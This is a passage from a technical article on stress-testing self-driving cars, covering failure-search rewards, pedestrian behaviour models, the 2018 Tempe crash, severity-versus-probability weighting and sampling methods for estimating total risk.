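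A second safe distance applies to sideways movement, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The car must brake if the distance along the road became too short last, and must not move sideways towards the pedestrian if the sideways distance did. A car that keeps straight while someone walks into its side has therefore behaved properly.

The modified reward counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. Corso and colleagues trained one solver with the ordinary reward and one with the modified reward, and generated 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. With the modified reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight at a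 pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

This makes the results more useful to an engineer, but it also relies on the rules' definition of a car's duties to other people. Under the part of the rules used here, a car has no duty to slow down for somebody on the kerb until both distances are too short. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is already within 9.1 metres, the sideways distance may be the last to become too short, and the car may then not be at fault under the rules. A more cautious driver might have slowed down earlier. A fault-based search could therefore discard some collisions caused by the defect that layout 2 exposed. Corso and colleagues left combining the two new rewards to future work.

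### Likely failures may be minor ones

None of these rewards measures how badly anyone is hurt. Lee and colleagues state that they do not distinguish between degrees of failure, and that once the search has found a failure, it only increases the likelihood. Scenario D, the brush with an almost stopped car, therefore gets a higher reward than the far more harmful scenario A. This happens in practice, since most of the 25 pedestrian-caused failures involved a car that had already stopped.

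*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) notes that failures could be collisions or near misses. Including near misses would make the problem worse. Narrowing the definition of failure, as mentioned earlier, helps. With the invented figures for the four crosswalk scenarios, a search limited to accidents with at least a 5 per cent chance of death would return A. A threshold of 20 per cent would return B, and one of 50 per cent would return C. Running the search at several thresholds gives the most likely accident at each level of severity, but the tester still has to decide how much each level matters.

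Another option is to include severity in the reward. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, did this for software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. A failure occurred when the length of a predicted turn disagreed with the length implied by its angle and radius. Apart from a constant multiplier, the reward for a failure was

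log p + 100 log(x/h)

where p is the likelihood of the flight plan, x is the largest error in the length of a turn, and h is the error at which a failure begins. In 5,000 trials, the search found 4,394 failures, compared with 5 for random sampling. Many of them had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row.

The factor of 100 makes the search maximize p multiplied by the hundredth power of x/h, so a flight plan with twice the error scores higher even if it is 10³⁰ times less likely. Without the factor, the search would maximize p multiplied by x/h, which is close to expected harm if harm grows in proportion to the error. Moss and colleagues chose the factor to keep the likelihood from dominating the other term, and they caution that their reward may not suit other problems. Adding severity to a reward therefore requires deciding how to weigh it against likelihood.

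### A likelihood that is not a probability

The last difficulty is defining "likely", because a pedestrian's acceleration can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability of any exact value is zero. The behaviour model instead gives a probability density, which the tester must add up over a range of values to get a probability.

Suppose a pedestrian's sideways acceleration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. The density at the centre of the curve is about 4, which is greater than one and so cannot be a probability. If the tester measures the acceleration in centimetres per second squared instead, the density falls to 0.04. Over 50 time steps, this change of units would reduce the likelihood of the whole path by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, although the pedestrian moves in the same way.

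This is why a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the near-collision during the pilot's delay does not mean that it happens five times in a quintillion flights. Lee and colleagues call such figures an "unnormalized measure of likelihood". They can be used to compare paths with the same starting point and number of steps, because changing the units then affects both equally. Comparisons between paths of different lengths are less reliable. Another of their encounters has a density about twelve times higher, but it reached its near-collision after 48 seconds instead of 36, so the two densities are products over different numbers of steps.

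Even when a comparison is fair, the path with the highest density may not belong to the most probable kind of accident. Suppose a collision occurs if the pedestrian's acceleration falls within either of two ranges. The first has a density of 4 and a width of 0.001, so its probability is 0.004. The second has a density of 1 and a width of 0.05, so its probability is 0.05. A most-likely-failure search returns a path from the first range, although collisions from the second are more than twelve times as probable.

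Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say that knowing the most likely failure provides a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This is true of individual paths if the search has found the most likely one, but they acknowledge that it can return a local optimum instead. The bound does not apply to the total failure probability, which sums the contributions of all failing paths.

A tester can roughly estimate how wide a range of behaviour leads to a particular accident by replaying it many times with small random changes to the pedestrian's movements. If nearly every replay still ends in a collision, many pedestrians who move in similar ways would be hit too. If a change of a few centimetres prevents the collision, the accident depends on a coincidence that its likelihood score does not reflect.

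## Modelling how people behave and the errors this brings

Adaptive stress testing takes its likelihoods from a model of how people behave. Testers can build this model by assuming a distribution, measuring what people do in traffic and in crashes, simulating how a pedestrian perceives and decides, or training a program on recorded traffic. The choice of method matters most for rare behaviour, because such behaviour causes many failures and testers have the least data on it.

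### Assumed distributions

The simplest model is an assumed distribution, such as the bell curve that Koren and colleagues use for a pedestrian's acceleration. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation, and it captures people's tendency to keep doing what they are already doing, but it leaves out almost everything else. If a pedestrian glances at the car, hesitates and then hurries, the model treats this as a series of unrelated accelerations.

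The probability of rare behaviour also depends heavily on the standard deviation. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration follows a normal distribution and differs from its expected value by at least 0.5 metres per second squared, in either direction. If the standard deviation is 0.1, this is a difference of at least five standard deviations, with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is 0.25, it is at least two, with a probability of about 1 in 22, which is about 79,000 times higher. If an accident needs three such movements at independent time steps, the probability of all three is about 500 trillion times higher.

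An error of this size could overturn the ranking of the four crosswalk scenarios. If the probability of scenario C, the last-moment leap, depended on a single movement of this kind, the wider curve would raise it from 10⁻¹² to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Expected deaths from C would then be about 40 per billion approaches, eight times as many as from A.

A few dozen measurements would show whether the standard deviation is closer to 0.1 or 0.25, but not how common extreme behaviour is. Suppose that 99 per cent of pedestrians have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 1 per cent, who are drunk or late for a train, have one of 0.25. A tester who fits a single bell curve to the whole crowd will get a standard deviation of 0.103 and estimate the probability of a departure of 0.5 at about 1 in a million. The true probability is about 1 in 2,200, more than 400 times higher, and almost all of it comes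 from the unusual 1 per cent.

### Crash records and traffic measurements

Real data can replace some of these assumptions. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, compared crash records from Germany and Sweden with sensor measurements of ordinary traffic at two crossings, one in Norway and one in Stockholm. In reconstructed German crashes in which the pedestrian came from the right, the pedestrian's speed two seconds before impact averaged 7.0 kilometres per hour, with a standard deviation of 4.4. In Stockholm, pedestrians two seconds away from the crossing averaged 4.7 kilometres per hour, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

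A running speed of 12 kilometres per hour is 1.1 standard deviations above the average in the crash records and 5.6 above the average in the Stockholm measurements. If both sets of speeds were normally distributed, about 1 pedestrian in 8 would go at least that fast in the crash records, and about 1 in 100 million in the Stockholm measurements.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people run. Crash records include only collisions, and running probably makes a collision more likely. If 2 per cent of pedestrians ran, and a runner was ten times as likely as a walker to have a collision, runners would make up 17 per cent of the casualties. A tester who took that share as the frequency of running would overstate it by a factor of more than eight. The Stockholm figure understates the frequency. The sensors recorded 9,089 pedestrians, so a probability of 1 in 100 million comes from the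 shape of the bell curve, not from the measurements.

Traffic measurements show ordinary habits that a model misses if its simulated pedestrians walk straight across at a constant speed. Petersson and colleagues found that pedestrians in Stockholm slowed down as they approached the crossing and sped up just before stepping into the road. At the Norwegian site, many people took shortcuts and stepped off the kerb well outside the painted lines.

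Where crossing pedestrians are hit also varies between datasets. Of 1,017 German crashes in which a pedestrian crossed the car's path, 62 per cent happened away from a designated crossing. The share was 34 per cent in Swedish insurance records and 37 per cent in a Swedish database of fatal crashes. Some of the difference may come from how each database selects and codes cases. These are shares of crashes, so they do not measure how many people cross in such places or how dangerous it is to cross there.

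### Simulating the pedestrian's decision

Records show what people did, but a tester often needs to know what the same person would have done if the car had arrived a second earlier. Cognitive models are used to estimate this by simulating the decision. Wang and colleagues used one called COMMOTIONS, which represents how a pedestrian perceives the car, decides whether to cross and starts to move. Because the model includes random variation, the same simulated pedestrian may cross in one run and wait in the next. The model's developers had compared it with how people behaved towards each other in a simulator study.

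At the zebra crossing, the human-like simulated pedestrians reacted sensibly to the approaching car. About 10 per cent crossed before it when it was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did when it was 18 seconds away. The driving simulator's built-in pedestrian often crossed first even at 6 seconds, and at that timing it made the simulator's own driving program brake abruptly in more than 80 per cent of runs. The human-like pedestrians did so in fewer than 20 per cent of runs at any timing.

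This comparison supports Wang and colleagues' criticism of exaggerated test pedestrians. They object to Yang's suicidal pedestrian and to the jaywalker in their own braking experiment because such models are designed more for difficulty than for plausibility. A car tuned for them may become too cautious around real people, though an implausible pedestrian can still reveal a fault.

Wang and colleagues found dangerous encounters without exaggerating anyone's behaviour. The eight risky individuals among their 100 differed from the rest only in ordinary ways. Their risky encounters mostly began when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, and none of the eight was at risk on every run. The search had picked the worst timing for each person, so these results do not mean that 8 per cent of encounters are unsafe. Estimating that percentage would require data on how often each timing occurs and how common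 each kind of pedestrian is.

Wang and colleagues note that the model leaves out group behaviour, cultural norms and signals like eye contact. They tested it with only one pedestrian and one car at a time.

### Learning from recorded traffic

Generative traffic models learn from recordings to predict each road user's next movement. They can learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules, such as how drivers negotiate a crowded junction, but they learn little about situations that are rare in the recordings. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, examined the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving. In 20.44 per cent of the recordings, the car that a tester would replace with the system under test never moves. In 30.39 per cent, no other road user is within ten metres of it at the start. A search that changes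 only what happens next has few ways to create danger in such scenes, so Wu and colleagues trained a model to generate more promising starting positions.

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, used a generative model to keep a search within plausible behaviour. Every half second, a hostile vehicle can choose from 3,969 moves, which combine 63 levels of acceleration with 63 rates of turning. The model ranks these moves by likelihood, and the program discards all but the top 20. A second model, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the tested car could still avoid a collision after each remaining move. Among the moves that leave the car a way to avoid a collision, the program chooses the one that brings the hostile vehicle closest to the car. If no move leaves such a way out, it chooses the one that comes nearest to restoring it.

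Cui and colleagues first had the tested car repeat its recorded path without reacting, and measured how often the hostile vehicle hit it. They then put a driving program in control and measured how often it resolved the situation without a crash. On the Waymo data, the hostile vehicle hit the unreacting car in 76.1 per cent of scenarios, and the driving program resolved 86.5 per cent. ADV-BMT, a rival method without these limits, had a collision rate of 91.5 per cent, but the driving program resolved only 32.4 per cent of its scenarios. When Cui and colleagues removed the avoidability rule from their own method, the resolved share fell to 52.7 per cent.

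The high share of resolved scenarios is good evidence that most of these collisions were avoidable. It also means that the driving program failed in at most 13.5 per cent of the scenarios, so the 76.1 per cent reflects the hostile vehicle much more than any weakness in the program.

The results depend strongly on how many moves the program keeps, as the following figures for the Waymo data show. A zero in the last column would mean that the hostile vehicle's speeds had the same distribution as the recorded speeds.

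| Moves kept at each step | Collisions with an unreacting car | Scenarios the driving program resolved | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Keeping the 20 most likely moves sets the cut-off by rank, not probability, so the twentieth move may be fairly common at a busy junction and extremely rare on an empty road. Unlikely moves also compound. If the hostile vehicle makes a move one-tenth as likely as the top choice at each of ten steps, its whole path is ten billion times less likely than one made entirely of top choices. A series of individually plausible moves can therefore make an implausible path, even if the cut-off guarantees realistic moves, as Cui and colleagues say.

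### Requiring that the crash be avoidable

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the search by physics instead of likelihood. It searches for crashes that a car could physically avoid but the tested driving program does not. At every moment, it separately scores whether a collision is still avoidable and how close the program is to crashing.

The avoidability score adapts the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes instant reactions and the hardest braking the vehicles can manage, then accounts for whether steering could help. The crosswalk car, braking at 8 metres per second squared, would need 7.8 metres to stop. If the obstacle is closer than that, the car cannot avoid it by braking alone but might still steer around it.

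The danger score comes from a neural network that learns during the search. Reinforcement learning trains the hostile vehicle to increase the danger. When the avoidability score is below a threshold or about to fall below it, the training switches to restoring a way to escape. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training to produce both comfortably avoidable and barely avoidable situations.

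In tests of the method on eight kinds of traffic scenario, three driving programs crashed in an average of 89.3 per cent of runs, compared with 83.1 per cent for the best earlier method, ChatScene. These programs were very simple and received only four pieces of information, such as their own speed and whether a vehicle was ahead. A more capable program that drives from raw sensor data crashed in only 16 of 100 left-turn cases.

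Ruan and colleagues then retrained one of the simple programs on the crashes they had found. On routes it had not trained on, its crash rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent after training on ChatScene's scenarios. This is strong evidence that many of the original failures could be corrected. But the final test also used artificially dangerous scenes, so it does not measure how much safer the program would be in ordinary traffic.

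Neither score measures how likely a human driver is to behave like the hostile vehicle, so a tester calculating expected harm cannot use the crash rate of 89.3 per cent as a probability. The tester could estimate that probability separately by running the resulting paths through a traffic model like the one from Cui and colleagues.

An avoidability rule can also exclude accidents that matter. When someone runs out from behind a parked van, as in scenario B, it may be too late for the car to avoid a collision by the time the person becomes visible. A driver who had slowed down before reaching the van might have avoided it, so whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on how far back the tester starts the assessment.

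### The Tempe collision

A behaviour model can also leave out something that people do regularly. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board stated in its 2019 final report that she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and that the nearest one was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

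The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It could have stopped in about 29 metres once the brakes were fully on, even at the software's maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path.

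NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how this happened. The software predicted an object's path partly from its past movement and partly from a goal based on its classification. For example, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past movement. It also gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict the path of a pedestrian without a goal from their speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

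This omission was one of several causes. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash. It relied on the operator, who was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticized Uber's oversight of its operators and its wider safety culture.

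The German crash data show that crossing away from a crosswalk was not unusual. The crash history at the site itself listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, so someone modelling the danger from local crashes could easily have judged it negligible. But when the city counted people along about 500 feet of the road for one day in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. The NTSB warns that a nearby musical event probably inflated the count, which also doesn't show how many people crossed the road. Still, it shows that people walked along that stretch even though it had no pavements.

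Leaving out a behaviour is a worse error than underestimating its probability. A behaviour with a probability of zero adds nothing to expected harm, however severe the accident it could cause. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a search for the most likely failure would also never choose a scenario that includes the behaviour. If the test pedestrians crossed only at crosswalks, Uber's software could have passed every simulated test and still had this defect.

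### Checking a behaviour model

One check is to keep some of the data out of the fitting and see how well the model predicts it. Testers should also count rare movements, because ordinary walking dominates the average fit. With one observation from each of 9,089 pedestrians, the single bell curve fitted to the mixed crowd would predict about 0.01 departures of 0.5 metres per second squared or more, while the correct model would predict about four. Even one or two such departures would be a clear warning that the single curve is wrong. It is best to hold out entire locations as well, since a model that fits pedestrians in Stockholm can still be wrong about pedestrians in Norway.

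Testers should also vary the model and repeat the search. At the crosswalk, they could try standard deviations of both 0.1 and 0.25, or replace the bell curve with a cognitive model. If the same failure comes first each time, its ranking does not depend much on the choice of model. If the ranking changes, testers know which behaviour to measure more carefully. Modelling choices can have a large effect on results. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of permitted moves from 10 to 20, their collision rate rose from 20.3 to 76.1 per cent.

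Finally, testers can put a floor under the probability of behaviour that is possible but absent from their data. One way is to mix the fitted model with a broader one:

p = (1 − ε) × p(fitted) + ε × p(broad)

Here, ε is the weight given to the broader model. With standard deviations of 0.1 for the fitted model and 0.25 for the broader one, an ε of 0.01 raises the probability of a departure of at least 0.5 from 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 2,200.

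How low the floor can be depends partly on the amount of data. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of never seeing it among n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. For 9,089 pedestrians, 3/n is about 1 in 3,000. A tester who never sees the behaviour in a sample of that size cannot conclude from the sample alone that it is much rarer than 1 in 3,000.

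The floor should apply to a whole manoeuvre, not to each time step. If the floor is 1 in 1,000 per step, a movement lasting three steps can still have a probability as low as one in a billion. But a floor of 1 in 3,000 for every conceivable manoeuvre would be far too high, because the last-moment leap would then rank above the pedestrian who walks off the kerb. Testers can instead set higher floors for things people are known to do, like crossing away from a crosswalk, and much lower floors for things nobody has reported.

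## Computing risk for one scenario and for all of them

A behaviour model gives the probability of a scenario. To compute risk, a tester also needs a figure for severity, a rule for combining it with probability, and a way to add up the risk of scenarios too numerous to list.

### From impact speed to injury

In the four-scenario table, severity is the pedestrian's chance of dying if the scenario occurs. For a simulated collision, the tester has to work this figure out from the details of the impact. de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, describe two ways of doing so. One is to simulate the impact itself with a biomechanical model of the body. The other is to use a curve that relates the chance of injury to features of the collision, most commonly the change in speed. Researchers typically fit such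 curves by logistic regression, which gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(a − bv))

where v is the speed and the crash data determine a and b. The HABIT benchmark's formula for serious injury, given earlier, has this form. It gives a chance of 15 per cent at an impact speed of 5 metres per second, 30 per cent at 8 and 70 per cent at 14. The curve is steepest at about 11 metres per second, where slowing down by one metre per second cuts the chance of serious injury by 7 percentage points. At 2 metres per second, the same reduction cuts it by less than 2 points.

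Because the curve is not a straight line, a tester has to average the chances of injury rather than the speeds. Suppose half the collisions in a scenario happen at 2 metres per second and half at 11.17. The average chance of serious injury is 29 per cent, but the formula gives only 22 per cent at the average speed.

Two studies can also report different severities for the same crash because they count different injuries. De Gelder and colleagues count moderate injuries and worse. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start one grade higher on the same medical scale, at serious injuries. Both include injuries that people survive, so neither figure should be listed as expected deaths.

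Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians, using American crash records. Their input is the change in speed that each party undergoes:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

Here, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kilograms at 11.17 metres per second hits a pedestrian of 75 kilograms crossing at 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 10.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The severity of a collision therefore depends on whose injuries the tester counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* tested planning software for automated cars in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. Software that counted everyone's risk exposed its own car to 7 to 9 per cent more risk than software that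 counted only its own car's risk, and it reduced the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and sex, partly to comply with ethics committees' recommendations, although both affect the outcome. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, cites a finding that a 70-year-old passenger is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If age matters similarly for pedestrians, a curve based on speed alone will understate the harm at a crosswalk outside a retirement home.

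### Weighing severity against probability

With both figures in hand, a tester can rank scenarios by the score

log(severity) + w × log(probability)

where w determines how much the probability counts. At w = 0, only severity matters. At w = 1, the score is the logarithm of severity times probability, so the ranking is the same as for expected harm. At very large values of w, the most probable scenario comes first. The following table gives the scores of the four crosswalk scenarios, using logarithms to base 10. The highest score is the one closest to zero.

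| Weight w | A: steady walk off the kerb | B: run from behind a van | C: last-moment leap | D: brush with a slow car | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −4.0 | C |
| 0.5 | −4.8 | −4.7 | −6.3 | −7.0 | B |
| 1 | −8.3 | −8.7 | −12.3 | −10.0 | A |
| 3 | −22.3 | −24.7 | −36.3 | −22.0 | D |

The top choice is C when the weight w is below 0.10, B from 0.10 to 0.60, A from 0.60 to 2.70, and D above that. The top choice changes at the weight where two scenarios tie. B is four times as severe as A, but A is ten times as likely, so they tie when 10ʷ = 4, which gives w = 0.60. C is 2.5 times as severe as B, but B is 10,000 times as likely, so they tie when 10,000ʷ = 2.5, which gives w = 0.10. A tester who is unsure whether w should be 0.8 or 2 would work on A first in either case.

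The weight also determines how much more severe a rarer accident must be to get the same score. An accident ten times rarer than another must be 10ʷ times as severe, which is about three times at w = 0.5, ten times at w = 1 and a hundred times at w = 2. For flight-planning software, Moss and colleagues used a reward that multiplied the logarithm of the error by 100, which corresponds to a weight of 0.01. In the crosswalk example, that weight would select C.

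Weights below 1 favour severe accidents, but Goodall gives a reason to depart from expected harm in the other direction. The US Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, but most people would not apply that figure to miners trapped underground. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should increase steeply as death becomes more likely. Under such a rule, as with w above 1, one person facing certain death counts for more than ten people who each face a 10 per cent chance of dying.

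A planner can also combine several weights. One term in Geisslinger and colleagues' software averages probability times harm over everyone involved, which corresponds to w = 1. Another is based on the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability, which corresponds to w = 0. The designer has to choose how much each term counts.

### Penalties that miss the largest expected harm

Search programs often handle the trade-off by penalizing improbable scenarios. They take a measure such as the distance by which the car misses the pedestrian, subtract a weight times the scenario's probability or its logarithm, and minimize the result. Lee and colleagues' aircraft reward, which the search maximizes, does the same by subtracting the miss distance and adding the logarithm of the likelihood.

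Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, use a similar objective to generate many different failures. Written as a quantity to minimize, and leaving out a constant, it is

Δ² / 2ε − log p

where Δ is the distance from failure, p is the likelihood density and ε sets how strictly the program insists on a failure. With ε at 0.1, missing the pedestrian by half a metre costs as much as making the scenario 3.5 times less likely. With ε at 0.01, it costs as much as making it about 270,000 times less likely. Delecki and colleagues found that values in this range worked well. In a collision, Δ is zero and only the likelihood matters, so the objective does not distinguish between a gentle impact and a fatal one.

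A tester could fix this by replacing the distance with severity, but a simple sum of severity and probability can miss the scenario with the largest expected harm, which is A in the four-scenario table. If the program maximizes severity + λ × probability, C comes first when λ is below about 500,000 and D comes first above it. No value of λ selects A or B. If the program uses the logarithm of the probability but leaves severity as it is, the choice changes from C to B at λ = 0.075 and from B to D at about 0.10, but no value of λ selects A.

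This happens because A is neither the most severe scenario nor the most probable. A scenario that is extreme in one respect can have a higher sum than one that is fairly high in both, even when its product is lower. Adding the logarithms of severity and probability avoids the problem, because that sum is the logarithm of their product.

### The car behind the truck

Goodall discusses a patent awarded to Google that uses expected harm to make a driving decision. A self-driving car has stopped at an intersection behind a large truck, which blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, but that carries some risk. The patent multiplies a magnitude by a probability for each thing that could go wrong:

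| Bad outcome | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Getting hit from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Getting hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing information from the camera's current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
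| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The pedestrian accident is five times as severe as the collision with an oncoming vehicle but ten times less likely, so its penalty is half as large. With the weighted score, the pedestrian accident would rank above the collision for any w below 0.70.

The pedestrian's penalty is also the same as the penalty for losing a camera view. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, so they don't show how Google values a pedestrian's life. But the calculated risk depends heavily on them. If the car plans to turn right, for example, the disruption to its route counts for more than six times as much as everything else in the table combined.

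Goodall sees an advantage in having such a table. After a crash, investigators could use the calculation to trace why the car moved, and engineers could then correct a probability or a magnitude. This would be harder with a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

### When failures begin and how bad they are

To compute the weighted score, a tester needs measurements of both severity and probability. The June 2026 study *When and How Severely*, by two NVIDIA employees, shows why a tester can't use one in place of the other. They tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation of it, on 1,996 recorded clips. They ran each clip under eight disturbances: four levels of random noise in the camera images, darkening, brightening and two densities of fog.

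The highest noise level at which the model stayed within the 15 per cent error budget was 50 for lane-keeping and 70, the highest tested, for stop signals and intersections.

To measure severity, they looked at the tests in which the disturbance changed the model's explanation. In those tests, the planned path moved about five times as far as in the others. They sorted these path changes into six bands, from a slight wobble to an emergency manoeuvre. A larger share of the changes fell into the two highest bands at stop signals and intersections than in lane-keeping.

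They attribute the difference to the information each kind of scene requires. A traffic light or a crossing car is a high-contrast object that remains visible through heavy noise. But if the model gets it wrong, it drives on when it should stop, and its path changes completely. Lane-keeping relies on fine details that noise quickly obscures, but the resulting errors are small.

Their counts also allow a rough estimate of how often a severe change occurs per test:

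| Scene | Noise tolerated | Tests with a changed explanation | Share of those in the two highest bands | Severe changes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2 |
| Stop signals | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9 |
| Intersections | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1 |

On this measure, intersections are the worst of the four, although they tolerate the most noise. Explanations changed more often at intersections than in lane-keeping, which casts some doubt on the claim that failures at intersections are rare. "Noise tolerated" measures when the average error passes a limit, and a changed explanation is a different kind of failure.

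The noise limits are uncertain too. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their clips, stop signals reached the top level in only 56 per cent of the samples and intersections in only 58 per cent. The severity bands measure how far the planned path moved and don't record whether the car would have hit anything. The study therefore supports the claim that the two rankings can differ better than it supports the claim that intersections are more dangerous than open lanes.

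### Adding up the scenarios

Engineers can rank scenarios to decide what to work on first, but whoever decides whether to release the car needs to know the total risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies three quantities for each scenario: how often it occurs, how likely it is to end in a crash, and how bad the crash would be. The total risk is the sum of these products over every scenario in the conditions the car was designed for.

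The total makes sense only with a weight of 1. Dividing scenario D into twenty equally likely versions does not change the total expected harm, but with w = 0.5 the computed total would rise by a factor of about 4.5, because there would be twenty probability terms, each only √20 times smaller than the original. Other weights can still help to choose between scenarios.

A long list of rare scenarios can account for most of the total risk. Suppose C, the last-moment leap, has 100,000 distinct variants, each as likely and as deadly as C. Each one adds 0.0005 expected deaths per billion approaches, but together they add 50, ten times as many as A. These variants are additional accidents, unlike the twenty versions of D, so they raise the total from about 7 to 57. Eliminating A would then prevent fewer than one death in ten.

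Five features of the leap, such as its timing, speed and direction, with ten possible values each, are enough to produce 100,000 variants. Yang and Bärgman (2025) note that the number of crash scenarios to simulate grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so simulating them all becomes infeasible.

This matters when a developer decides which failures to accept. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) suggests that developers may accept extremely unlikely failures as residual risk, such as a car failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing. This is reasonable for one such failure, but a developer who examined the 100,000 variants of C one at a time could dismiss each of them for a good reason and so accept most of the expected deaths. The developer has to compare the total risk from the dismissed failures with the acceptable risk.

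### Plain sampling

Sampling can estimate the total without a list of scenarios. In crude Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws approaches at random from the behaviour model, simulates each one, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Every variant of C can turn up with the probability the model gives it, even if nobody has thought of it.

Delecki and colleagues tried this on a version of the crosswalk problem from Koren and colleagues. Only ten of 20,000 runs (0.05 per cent) ended in a collision. The typical relative error of such an estimate is about 1/√(number of failures), or 32 per cent here.

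For a safer car, the number of runs soon becomes impractical. The four crosswalk scenarios have a combined probability of 1.11 × 10⁻⁶, so the tester would need about 90 million runs to see a hundred failures and reduce the error to 10 per cent. Estimating expected deaths with the same precision would take about 1.3 billion runs, because scenario D accounts for 90 per cent of the failures but hardly any of the deaths.

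Testers often see no failures. After n runs without one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, as it was for behaviour that never appears in traffic data. A million runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure probability is probably below 3 in a million. A car with all four crosswalk failures would pass such a test about one time in three.

The tester would need 30 million runs without a failure to lower the bound to the probability of A alone, and 3 trillion to lower it to the probability of C. The bound also doesn't measure severity. If any failure might be fatal, a million runs without a failure are compatible with up to 3,000 deaths per billion approaches, more than 400 times the true figure of 7.1.

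### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x under the behaviour model and q(x) the probability with which the tester simulates it. The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/n) × Σ R(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where R is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of each failure. If the tester makes a scenario a thousand times more common in the simulation, each failure in it counts for a thousandth.

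Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 runs into the road and the car hits 10 per cent of runners but no walkers. The probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 plain simulations, the tester would expect one runner and probably no collision. If the tester instead makes half the pedestrians run, there will be about 5,000 runners and 500 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is 1 in 100,000. The typical error is about 4 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 50 million simulations to be that accurate.

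The method depends on a good choice of q. A tester who simulated only runners would miss any collisions with walkers, however many simulations they ran. De Gelder and colleagues state that, to avoid this, q must be greater than zero wherever a failure is possible.

Even then, the estimate can be misleading. Suppose the car also hits one walker in a million. With half the pedestrians walking, the tester has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing such a collision in 10,000 runs. But each walker has a weight of about 2, so a single collision would raise the estimate to about twenty times the true value. Most testers would get a slightly low estimate, and a few would get one far too high.

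De Gelder and colleagues find a suitable q in two stages. They first run plain sampling and rank the runs by their shortest time to collision, which measures how close each run came to a crash. They then build q by placing a small bell curve around each of the most critical runs and averaging the curves. Since a bell curve never reaches zero, q meets the condition everywhere.

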